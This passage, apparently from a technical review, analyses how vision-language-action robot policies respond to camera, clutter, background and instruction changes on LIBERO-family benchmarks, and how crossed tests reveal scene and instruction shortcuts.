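All the policies trained on standard data are still weak when the camera changes. ΔWAM is particularly weak on layout changes, while $\pi_{0.5}$ handles them fairly well.

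Comparisons between papers need some caution, because the same named policy can score very differently. Under camera changes, Fei and colleagues measured $\pi_0$ at 13.8%, while a rerun listed in *ΔWAM* gives 61.0%. Their unperturbed scores are close, at 94.2% and 91.3% respectively. This 47-point gap under camera changes is larger than most differences between policies in these tables.

### Clutter

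LIBERO-Plus counts added objects as one kind of change, regardless of their number or position. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) measured how cluttered each scene is. They started from feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision that combines the variation in color, contrast and orientation across an image at several scales. They computed it for both the robot's view and a view from above, since the robot's view can hide objects in the arm's way, and combined the two values.

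They then built 6,000 scenes in SimplerEnv by adding 1 to 12 household objects to six standard tasks. They left out distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous, kept some space around the target object, and allowed at most half of that object to be hidden. Three VLAs, all trained on the same two real-robot datasets, attempted every task.

| Policy | Success in original scenes | Success in cluttered scenes |
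|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% |

Rasouli and colleagues report a largest loss of 34%, which is the drop in SpatialVLA's success rate in percentage points. The relative drop was 59%. Success generally declined as the clutter measure rose. The number of distractors was a less useful guide, because adding more than five made little difference.

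Although $\pi_0$ and CogACT have nearly the same average success rate, they often solve different scenes. At least one of the three policies succeeded in about 67% of the scenes, while the best single policy succeeded in 48%. Rasouli and colleagues state that CogACT shares only about 45% of its successes with $\pi_0$, but this is too low to fit their other figures. If the two policies succeed in 48% and 47% of scenes, and all three together solve only 67%, then the two must both succeed in at least 28% of all scenes, which is 58% of CogACT's successes. The 45% would fit if it were a share of the scenes that any policy solved. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since $\pi_0$ starts each action chunk from random noise and may not solve the same scene twice.

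Some failures occurred because the robot took the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. Collisions were also common: $\pi_0$ touched a distractor in 84% of the scenes and CogACT in 87%, and each completed the task without any such contact in only about 10%. Hitting a box on the way to the right target is a problem with avoiding obstacles, not with telling objects apart. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures how much a policy disturbs the distractors and finds that world action models often disturb them less than VLAs do, a difference that success rates do not capture.

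Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR5e arm. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on 42 demonstrations for each of four skills, with no distractors in view, and tested it in 216 scenes with 0 to 16 distractors. The policy succeeded in 47% of the scenes and sometimes reached for the wrong object even when there was only one distractor. Adding 45 demonstrations per skill with distractors present raised success to 65%. They did not train a comparison policy with 45 additional demonstrations per skill without distractors, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the distractors and how much from having about twice the data.

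### Backgrounds, lighting and color on real robots

New backgrounds seem to have little effect in simulation, where OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds in 93.3% of trials. They appear to matter more on real robots, though the evidence comes from very few trials. The supplement to *LIBERO-Plus* describes a cookie-picking task on which a policy succeeded in 66.7% of unperturbed trials, but in only 26.7% when either the background or the camera was changed. As the background changes became more severe, success fell from 60% to 20% and then 0%. The overall rates of 66.7% and 26.7% fit 15 trials per condition, with 10 successes against 4. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about once in 15 comparisons.

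*ΔWAM* tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a two-armed robot with dexterous hands that had to move ingredients in the order an instruction gave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's average progress through the task was 0.73 under standard conditions, 0.53 under red light, and 0.10 under green light or with a new tabletop background. Each of these averages covers only three trials, but the policy's progress at wiping a whiteboard also fell, from 0.57 to 0.10, when the background changed.

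Rasouli and colleagues cite a small study by Karamcheti and colleagues in which success fell by up to 50% when the distractors were replaced with similar objects in another color or with different objects. The target had not changed, so the policies were sensitive to objects that the task did not involve. It is unclear from this result whether the policies mistook a new distractor for the target or moved less accurately.

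### Why a fall in success does not identify a shortcut

A policy can choose the right task and the right object and still fail when the camera moves. Tsagkas and colleagues built a policy, w²VLA, that receives a map of where the target lies in each image. In their LIBERO-Plus test, they used object outlines from the simulator to make this map accurate, but success still fell from 88.6% to 9.8% under camera changes. They attribute the drop to the policy having learned a conversion from image positions to arm movements that is valid only for the training camera.

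The resulting errors can be large. If a camera looking straight down at the table is rotated by 30 degrees about its own axis, an object 40 cm from the gripper appears in a direction that is 30 degrees off. A policy using the old conversion would reach the right distance in the wrong direction and miss by $2\times 40\times\sin 15^\circ\approx 21$ cm, even though it had identified the object correctly.

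The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share one scene and one fixed camera, so a policy trained only on this suite cannot learn to choose the task by camera angle. OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on each suite separately, still succeeded in only 62.0% of Goal's camera variants.

When Tsagkas and colleagues added three to five distractor objects to a real table, the share of trials in which w²VLA handled the target properly fell from 100% to 66.7%. They observed that in the failed trials the gripper made imprecise contact, such as closing on empty air, but did not go to the wrong object.

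A stable score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. OpenVLA-OFT kept working when the walls and table changed, but it still fetched the usual object when Fei and colleagues named another one in the same scene. A policy that identifies the task from the arrangement of the objects should still succeed when only the background changes.

Ranking the factors by score does not show that policies depend most on the camera or the starting pose, because there is no common scale for comparing a 30-degree camera movement with a brick-patterned wall. Ma and colleagues warn that the categories in LIBERO-Plus differ in difficulty and composition, so comparing their scores does not establish causes. The order can also change from one benchmark to another. Under layout changes, ΔWAM scored 58.4% on LIBERO-Plus, its lowest result there, but 91.3% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots with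 the same seven factors. Under camera changes, it scored 60.9% on LIBERO-Plus and 19.1% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus.

Detecting a shortcut requires a crossed test, like the one with the two bags, which sets the changed factor to a value that training linked to a different task. A camera position that appears in no demonstration is not linked to any task, so even a policy with a strong camera shortcut may just miss every object it reaches for.

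## Testing whether the instruction changes what the robot does

To test a policy that takes instructions, researchers can keep the scene the same and change only the text. Any difference in what the robot does, apart from chance variation, comes from the change in wording. They use four versions of this test.

| Change to the text | Example, for "put the bowl on the plate" | What the result can show |
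|---|---|---|
| Remove it | An empty string | Whether the policy needs any text to do the scene's task |
| Scramble it | Random letters | Whether the policy does the scene's task when the text means nothing |
| Reword it | "Set the bowl down on the plate" | Whether the policy recognizes the same request in new words |
| Replace it | "Put the bowl on the stove" | Whether the policy switches to another feasible task on request |

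A good policy should behave the same way when the tester rewords the request, and differently when the tester replaces it with a different one. Tests that use an empty or meaningless instruction are harder to interpret because there is no agreed right response to either.

### Removing the instruction

*When Vision Overrides Language* ran three VLAs on LIBERO with and without the instruction text. All three had received instructions during training, unlike the blind policies in *LangForce*. The table gives success rates in percent.

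| Policy | Text at test time | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| | No | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Yes | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| | No | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| $\pi_0$ | Yes | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| | No | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

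Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT performs almost as well on Object but loses almost all of its performance on Goal. This is expected, because the scene identifies the task in Object but not in Goal. The paper concludes that all three policies retain high performance without language. That is fair for OpenVLA-OFT, but not for $\pi_0$, which loses four fifths of its successes.

As with the blind policies, a score near 10% in the Goal column suggests that OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ carried out some task in nearly every trial. $\pi_0$ scored 3.4%, so it completed a task in only about a third of its trials. Losing the text seems to have disrupted its movements as well as its choice of task.

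A generic command gives the policy a sentence but no information about the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a phrase such as "do something". $\pi_0$ averaged 26.3%, with 43.4% on Object and 30.2% on Long, well above its scores with no text. $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 46.9%, close to its score without text. The two papers may have used different versions of $\pi_0$, but the comparison suggests that part of $\pi_0$'s drop without text comes from the missing sentence itself and not from the missing information.

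### Familiar sentences in the wrong scene

More generally, tests that remove or scramble the text are hard to interpret because the policy never received an empty string or a row of random letters in training. If the success rate falls, the policy may have needed the meaning of the sentence, or the odd input may have upset its movements. If the success rate does not fall, the policy may ignore text altogether, or it may fall back on the usual task only when the text is useless.

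Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, avoid this by using a real training sentence that belongs to a different task. They run each LIBERO scene with the instruction for another task in the same suite, but keep the original success condition. In this crossed test, a success means that the robot did the scene's usual task although the instruction asked for something else. If $s_c$ is the success rate with the correct instruction and $s_w$ the rate with the wrong one, the share of the policy's success that depends on the instruction is

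$$\frac{s_c-s_w}{s_c}.$$

When OpenVLA-OFT was given the wrong instruction instead of the correct one, its success rate fell from 96.8% to 74.4% on the Spatial suite, a relative drop of 23%. It fell from 98.0% to 96.4% on Object, a relative drop of only 2%, and from 100% to 0% on Goal. The same architecture therefore follows the instruction on Goal but ignores it almost completely on Object.

A wrong instruction is a fair test only if the robot could carry it out. Li and colleagues checked this in the benchmark's task definitions. Every swapped instruction is feasible on Spatial and Goal, as are six of the ten on Object. In trials with those six, OpenVLA-OFT still did the usual task 96.0% of the time. None is feasible on Long, so OpenVLA-OFT's 87% score there shows that it continues with the usual task when the instruction names things the scene doesn't contain, which is a different fault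 from failing to follow a feasible instruction.

On Object, $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps 58% of its successes when the text is removed, but only 33% when the text names another task. Removing the text therefore underestimates how much this policy responds to an object's name.

The share is an upper limit on how much the policy needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction can mislead a policy that would have completed the task without one. The share also doesn't show whether the policy follows the new instruction, because the test checks only whether the robot completed the original task. A robot that failed the original task may have carried out the new instruction or done nothing useful.

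A policy that follows every swapped instruction could still have only memorized which movement goes with each sentence. In LIBERO-Goal, memorizing ten such pairs would be enough to pass. To rule this out, the tester has to request a task that the training demonstrations never showed in that scene.

### New requests in familiar scenes

*When Vision Overrides Language* introduces a benchmark of such requests, LIBERO-CF, where CF stands for counterfactual. It keeps the LIBERO layouts but assigns 50 new, feasible tasks in four suites. The targets in CF-Spatial are objects that had only been part of the background, and those in CF-Object are different objects. CF-Long has longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has targets absent from fine-tuning. Each task gets 50 trials. The grounding rate measures how often the gripper touched the requested object. The benchmark also records whether the gripper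 touched the object from the scene's usual task, and which of the two tasks the robot completed. The table gives percentages averaged over the four suites and includes X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
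| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

When these policies receive a new request, they may still complete the usual task. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 78.6% of trials where that task was not requested, which is a scene shortcut. One trial can count toward both touching columns. On CF-Spatial, $\pi_0$ touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the usual one in 37.1%, so it must have touched both in some trials.

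Completion rates also vary widely between suites, which the averages don't show. X-VLA completed 47.6% of the requested tasks on CF-Long and none on CF-Object. Low completion on CF-OOD is partly due to a lack of skill, because the policy may never have grasped an object shaped like the requested one.

To test how much the usual object caused these failures, the team removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions. Average success over the first three policies in the table doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. OpenVLA-OFT still reached the requested object in only 31.9% of trials. These gains show that in many of the earlier failures, the policy had the skill for the requested task. However, removing an object also clears the arm's path and leaves fewer things to touch by accident,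 so not all of the gain comes from weakening the shortcut.

In the removal test, $\pi_0$ needs text more than the other two policies, yet it completes the usual task in 45.0% of trials when the instruction clearly asks for something else. The two findings are compatible if $\pi_0$ needs some normal text to move properly, but the content of that text has a limited influence on which task it does. On Long, $\pi_0$ did the usual task in 15.6% of trials with no text and 30.2% with a generic command. On CF-Long, where the instructions ask for other tasks, it did the usual task in 63.1%. This comparison is loose, because the CF-Long instructions may share words with the usual ones, but one would expect a lower rate on CF-Long if $\pi_0$ mainly followed the meaning. Its 70.9% grounding rate on CF-Spatial shows that the meaning does have some influence. The paper attributes the differences between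 policies to architecture, training and the way they represent actions, but doesn't separate these causes.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, made a similar set of 59 new tasks in LIBERO layouts and ran $\pi_{0.5}$ 20 times on each. It succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Results depended on which part of the request had changed:

| What the new instruction changed | Tasks | Success rate |
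|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0.0% |
| The words that identify one of several identical objects | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao interpret the zero as evidence that the policy never redirects the object to a new place. Their measure cannot establish this, because it records only success. An arm that carried the bowl toward the stove and dropped it on the way would also score zero. LIBERO-CF records what the gripper touched. An equivalent measure for destinations could record how close the object came to each possible target.

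The same failure occurs on real robots. *When Vision Overrides Language* fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ for a Franka arm with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one of each of two alternatives, so the instruction can add at most about 0.5 bits of information beyond what the scene reveals. In a scene with three identical cups, the usual task was to pick up the middle one. The robot took the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right one. It grasped the middle cup successfully every time.

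When the choice was between cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, and the demonstrations usually picked Coke, the policy went for the requested can in 19 of 20 trials. The imbalance in the demonstrations was the same, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. Perhaps the pretrained model distinguishes named products more reliably than left from right, though ten trials per instruction in two scenes are weak evidence.

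### What LIBERO-PRO found

*LIBERO-PRO* reports that policies scoring above 90% on LIBERO fall to 0.0% after modest changes. The LIBERO-PRO benchmark varies the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. It either rewords the instruction or replaces it with a new task involving a different object or action. The team tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, with 50 trials per task.

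The collapse occurs mainly when objects move or the task changes, while new colors, wordings and backgrounds have smaller and more variable effects. With objects moved, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded in 38% of trials on Goal, where OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ scored zero. In a separate test of how far an object can move, success dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units (probably meters) for OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, and beyond roughly 0.4 for $\pi_{0.5}$. These position results are weak evidence of whether a policy uses the instruction, because the instruction stays the same and remains correct. They are consistent with an instruction shortcut in which the arm goes to the object's old place.

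The scores for changed tasks are the ones that test whether a policy follows the instruction. As printed, however, the formula for a changed task alters the success condition but keeps the original instruction, so a perfectly obedient policy would score zero. The surrounding text describes redesigned tasks, so this may only be a mistake in the formula, but anyone using the benchmark should check that the instruction and the success condition change together.

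*LIBERO-PRO* also contains the best-known example of scrambled text, in which "xxx" or a string of random letters replaced the instruction to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. The arm followed nearly the same path and still picked up the salad dressing. *LIBERO-PRO* infers that the policy is largely insensitive to what words mean. The example is a single task, described without a trial count, and it resembles the tasks in the Object suite, where a policy can identify the task from the scene. It cannot support a general claim, because a policy insensitive to meaning could not distinguish the ten tasks in the Goal suite, where $\pi_{0.5}$ scores 98%.

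All three policies date from 2024 and 2025, so the zeros may not apply to newer ones. Later tests use the same benchmark with fewer trials. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) ran 20 trials per task and averaged four kinds of change (object, position, rewording and task) into one score per suite. This average can mislead, because a policy that had memorized one movement per scene might score 100% for new object colors and rewordings and 0% for new positions and tasks, and still average 50%.

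### Does rewording matter?

Studies of rewording seem to contradict each other. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording hurt performance less than almost any other kind of change. Hou and Zhao put the average loss at 25.3 points. According to Li and colleagues, Fei and colleagues concluded from tests with blank instructions that fine-tuned VLAs come to act on vision alone. The introduction to *LIBERO-PRO* describes severe sensitivity to minimal rewording, but its results section describes apparent stability.

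The most detailed evidence of sensitivity to wording comes from *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which contains 4,092 rewordings of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions. The rewordings vary how the action is expressed and how the object is named. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cooktop", "fire up the stove" or "could you turn on the stove?" The success rates of seven policy configurations fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did best, falling from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter did worst, falling from 98.2% to 46.3%.

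Changing the object's name lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90.0% of trials when the instruction kept the original noun and in 41.7% when a synonym replaced it. Training it on all four suites instead of Goal alone made no real difference. Less direct requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% with the original action wording to around 48% with questions and hints. Some of that loss is hard to blame on the policy, because a person might not take one of the hints, "the stove is still off", as a request either.

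Kim and colleagues also give more credit for success on harder rewordings. They define the distance between an instruction and its rewording as

$$d=1-\tfrac12(S_K+S_T),$$

where $S_K$ measures how similar the key words are and $S_T$ how similar the grammatical structure is. Weighting successes by this distance lowers VLA-Adapter from 46.3% to 36.1%, which means that it succeeded mostly on mild rewordings. $\pi_{0.5}$ falls only from 71.4% to 65.4%.

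To diagnose failed trials, Kim and colleagues compared the gripper's path with the average successful path for the task, using a distance measure that allows for differences in speed. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were further from that average than any success was. They take this to mean that the policy had misidentified the task. In many of these failures the arm probably did start on another task, but an arm that wandered or stopped could also end up this far from the average path. Checking whether the arm met the goal conditions of any of the other nine tasks would help distinguish these cases.

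Li and colleagues resolve most of the contradiction by making both measurements on the same policies. For each suite, the table shows the share of success that depends on the instruction and the change in success, in percentage points, when the training sentence is reworded.

| Policy | Measure | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Share that depends on instruction | 23% | 2% | 100% | 8% |
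| | Change after rewording | −1.0 | −1.6 | −10.4 | −3.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Share that depends on instruction | 27% | 67% | 100% | 39% |
| | Change after rewording | −1.2 | +1.0 | −7.2 | −4.0 |
| OpenVLA | Share that depends on instruction | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| | Change after rewording | −38.0 | −15.6 | −36.8 | −19.0 |

For OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, the drop in success is distinguishable from zero only on Goal. If a policy can succeed without understanding the instruction, changing the instruction has little effect on its success. LIBERO-Para uses only Goal, where the instruction matters most, whereas an average over four suites includes many tasks that a policy can identify from the scene alone.

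The type of rewording explains much of the remaining difference. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 33.2 points in LIBERO-Para but 10.4 with the rewordings of Li and colleagues, which kept every reference to an object. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that newer models not trained on LIBERO-Para's rewordings still score from 51.2% to 82.2% on it. The model with the best overall score on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly tests visual changes, came only fourth on LIBERO-Para, so a high overall score on LIBERO-Plus does not guarantee that a policy copes with new wording.

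Unlike the other two, the original OpenVLA does worse in every suite when the instruction is reworded, even where the scene reveals the task, so it isn't ignoring the text. But this doesn't show that it follows the text's meaning. On Spatial, typing errors and odd capitalization, sometimes combined with slight rewording, lowered its score by 28.8 points, and a change of sentence structure lowered it by 48.0. Across 210 rewordings, its score fell less when the new sentence was closer to the training sentence.

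One of the researchers also judged whether each rewording still described the same task, and decided that about a third did not. This judgment did not correlate with how many points OpenVLA lost when all the suites and types of rewording were pooled. But on Goal alone, OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on rewordings judged to change the task, compared with 31.8 on the rest, and OpenVLA-OFT lost 17.3 compared with 8.6. The labels are one person's, but these results suggest that an instruction's meaning has some effect on both policies when the scene alone does not determine the task.

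## Finding out which cue the policy follows

When a robot does a different task from the one it was told to do, something other than the instruction must have determined the task. It may have been the camera angle, the background, an object's color or the objects' positions. A crossed test checks one cue at a time by pairing the cue from one task with the instruction for another.

### Setting up a crossed test

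The test needs two tasks and two values of the suspected cue. Gerigk and colleagues ran this test on ALOHA, a two-armed research robot that had to place a cup on a left or right target. In the training demonstrations, purple cups always went left and green cups always went right, so two of the four combinations of color and target never appeared.

| Instruction | Purple cup | Green cup |
|---|---|---|
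| Place the cup on the left target | In training | Crossed: the color suggests right |
| Place the cup on the right target | Crossed: the color suggests left | In training |

After training, the tester runs all four combinations. The tester scores each crossed trial as a success if the robot completes the instructed task, a shortcut if it attempts the task that the cue suggests, or neither. The two trained combinations serve as a control, because a policy that fails on them lacks the skill for the task, whichever cue it follows.

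The tester should decide beforehand what counts as an attempt. On ALOHA, Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut when the arm on the cue's side closed its gripper to grasp the cup. Their rule for simulated tasks with two bowl positions is cruder. They counted a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong position when it first closed, so an arm that closed its gripper at random places would get a shortcut rate of about 50%.

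Reporting the two crossed combinations separately also helps. A policy that always goes left succeeds in one and appears to follow the color in the other. Averaged together, its 50% success and 50% shortcut rates look like partial reliance on color. The control would reveal such a policy's preference for the left, because the policy would also fail with the green cup in the trained combination, but a weaker preference might show up only in the crossed trials.

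### Six policies with swapped camera angles

Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned six policies on two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, each filmed from its own camera angle, a set-up they took from Xing and colleagues. They trained each policy with three random seeds and ran 40 trials per combination for each seed, or 240 crossed trials per policy. The table gives percentages for the largest difference in camera angle, with standard deviations across seeds. The last column gives the remaining percentage of crossed trials.

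| Policy | Success, trained pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 70 ± 9 | 0 ± 0 | 99 ± 1 | 1 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66 ± 4 | 0 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 50 ± 5 | 0 ± 1 | 100 ± 1 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 ± 4 | 4 ± 6 | 45 ± 26 | 51 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34 ± 8 | 4 ± 5 | 17 ± 28 | 79 |
| SmolVLA | 62 ± 3 | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | 90 |

MiniVLA is a compact VLA that outputs actions as tokens. SmolVLA is also much smaller than $\pi_0$, and the two policies named after it are modified versions of it.

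On crossed pairs, $\pi_0$ succeeds in 0% of trials and SmolVLA in 10%, but these similar success rates hide different failures. $\pi_0$ goes to the bowl associated with the camera angle almost every time, and SmolVLA never does. The shortcut rate alone would also be misleading, because SmolVLA scores a perfect 0% while failing 90% of the crossed trials, and a robot that never moved would get the same score.

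In those failed trials, SmolVLA's gripper must have first closed nearer the correct bowl or not closed at all. SmolVLA may have selected the correct bowl but not learned to reach it from that view, since its training data showed only the other task from there.

That explanation doesn't work for a second experiment, in which only the background changed. Gerigk and colleagues had a simulated two-armed robot in RoboTwin 2.0 move a cube to a mat on the left or the right. The background was brown in all the left-hand demonstrations and white in all the right-hand ones. When the backgrounds were swapped, four policies ($\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the two modified versions of SmolVLA) each had a shortcut rate of 100%. SmolVLA's was again 0%, but its success rate fell from 98% with the original backgrounds to 5% with the swapped ones. It had seen both backgrounds and practiced both movements, so only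 the pairing was new. The background disrupted the task without sending SmolVLA to the wrong mat, so a cue can affect a policy even when the shortcut rate is zero.

SmolVLA-VLM's shortcut rate varies widely across seeds. Its 17 ± 28% is consistent with two training runs with almost no shortcuts and one with about 50%, so a single run could have produced either result. SmolVLA-V1's 45% is also hard to interpret, because an arm that closed its gripper at random would score about the same under the bowl rule.

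### The same data, different shortcut rates

All six policies learned from the same two tasks, yet their shortcut rates range from 0% to 100%. To find out what besides the data affects this rate, Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model and kept the rest of its architecture. SmolVLA-V1, which uses SmolVLM1 instead of its successor SmolVLM2, had a shortcut rate of 45% in the camera test, compared with 0% for SmolVLA. A version with PaliGemma, the vision-language model used in $\pi_0$, was the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks of the models tried, but the version that used it also had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate. A stronger vision-language model therefore does not necessarily make a policy less prone to the shortcut.

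SmolVLA-VLM keeps SmolVLM2 but starts its action expert from random weights, so it lacks SmolVLA's earlier training on robot actions. This change alone raised the shortcut rate from 0% to 100% in the background test. It also complicates the comparison of vision-language models, because Gerigk and colleagues do not say whether SmolVLA-V1 kept the pretrained action expert. If it did not, the fair comparison is with SmolVLA-VLM. The two differ by 28 points in the camera test, which is only about 1.3 standard errors with three seeds each, and both reach 100% in the background test. The experiments clearly show that something besides the data matters, but they give weaker evidence of how much of the difference comes from the vision-language model.

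### Cup color and a towel on a real robot

On the real ALOHA robot, Gerigk and colleagues first made the cup's color the only cue to the task. They then added a second cue, a blue towel in the background of every purple-cup demonstration. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task and was tested in 20 trials per combination, or 40 crossed trials. The table gives percentages.

| Cue | Policy | Success, trained pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
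|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup color | SmolVLA | 95.0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| | SmolVLA-V1 | 95.0 | 57.5 | 17.5 |
| Cup color and towel | SmolVLA | 100.0 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| | SmolVLA-V1 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |

A policy that resists one cue may still follow another. When color was the only cue, both SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 usually followed the instruction. When the towel was added, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cues in every crossed trial. SmolVLA, which had never taken the shortcut in simulation, followed them in 11 of 40 trials.

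The towel always appeared with the purple cup, so this test cannot show whether the towel alone would have had the same effect. A tester could separate the two cues by putting a green cup in front of the towel. This scene pairs the color cue for right with the towel cue for left, so running both instructions in it would show which cue has more influence.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used crossed tests to find shortcuts. In LIBERO, they filmed one group of tasks from the left and another from the right. When they swapped the views, their baseline VLA never completed the instructed task, and 73% of the time it performed the task associated with the view. On a real robot, the target's color was correlated with the viewpoint in training, and the baseline completed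 29.7% of the crossed trials and took the shortcut in 47.2%.

Gerigk and colleagues used only two tasks in each set-up, so the cue alone was enough to identify the task. The shortcut might be weaker in a collection with dozens of tasks and partly overlapping cues. Their tests show that a policy can learn a shortcut in these two-task set-ups, but they don't measure how often policies trained on ordinary data do so.

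### How many trials a zero needs

A shortcut rate of 0% means little without the number of trials behind it. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no shortcut in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is 20 or more. After 20 trials without a shortcut, the true rate could still be about 14%. After 40, the number behind SmolVLA's zero with the colored cups, the bound is about 7%. It takes 59 clean trials to bring it below 5% and 299 to bring it below 1%.

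Rates above zero are uncertain too. SmolVLA-V1's 17.5% with colored cups is 7 of 40 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 32%. If two policies had the same true rate, a gap as large as 0 versus 7 of 40 would occur about once in 85 comparisons, so these two policies probably differ.

However, each policy in the ALOHA tests comes from a single training run. Running more trials improves the estimate for that trained network, but not for the architecture or the training method. In the simulated tests, SmolVLA had a rate of zero with all three seeds. By the same formula with $n=3$, up to 63% of training runs could still produce a policy that takes the shortcut. To support a claim about a training method, it is better to put some of the effort into more training runs than all of it into more trials.

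### Telling a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut

When a tester moves the named object, a scene shortcut and an instruction shortcut may send the arm to the same place. Suppose a policy learned to fetch the butter from one spot, and the tester swaps the butter with the milk but still asks for butter. If the arm goes to the butter's old spot, the policy may be repeating the scene's usual task, or it may have linked the word "butter" to that spot.

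In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding a second test in which the objects stay put and the instruction names a different object. They chose scenes where the possible destinations are in different places.

| What guides the arm | Named object moved, same instruction | Same scene, another object named |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The scene's usual place | The scene's usual place |
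| A memorized place for the named object | The same place | That object's place in its own training scene |
| The named object in the current image | The object's new position | The object's actual position |

They ran both tests on released versions of six VLAs in five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded which object the gripper was nearest when it first closed. The next table gives the results as percentages of trials. In the trials not included in these percentages, the arm went elsewhere. TurboVLA is a small VLA built for speed, and $\pi_0$-FAST is a version of $\pi_0$ that outputs actions as tokens.

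| Policy | Trials per test | Object moved: its old place | Object moved: the object | New request: scene's usual place | New request: named object's old place | New request: the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
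| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

When the object moves, five of the policies behave almost identically and nearly always return to its old place. The policies differ more clearly when the request names a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA always go to the scene's usual place, and SmolVLA usually does, which is a scene shortcut. The three $\pi$ policies show an instruction shortcut, because they mostly go to where the newly named object stood in its own training scene, even though another object is there now.

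The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ were mixed. It took the scene shortcut in 18% of the trials with a new request, but it was also the only policy to reach moved objects, in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of those 42, the object had moved to a spot from which the policy had learned to fetch other objects, so it may have simply repeated a learned motion. Not counting those 14 as successes lowers the rate from 21% to 14%. A later section covers how Zhang and colleagues looked inside the network to trace the conflict between the object's position and the memorized place.

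These results seem to conflict with *When Vision Overrides Language*, in which $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the scene's usual task in 60.9% of trials with a new request. The choice of objects may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues asked only for objects that the policy had learned to fetch in other scenes. Many LIBERO-CF requests are for objects that the policy had never learned to fetch, so it had no memorized place to go and may have relied on the scene instead.

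SmolVLA's scene shortcut also contrasts with the simulated tests by Gerigk and colleagues, where its shortcut rate was zero. The two teams used differently fine-tuned versions of SmolVLA and tested different cues, so neither result shows how the policy behaves in general.

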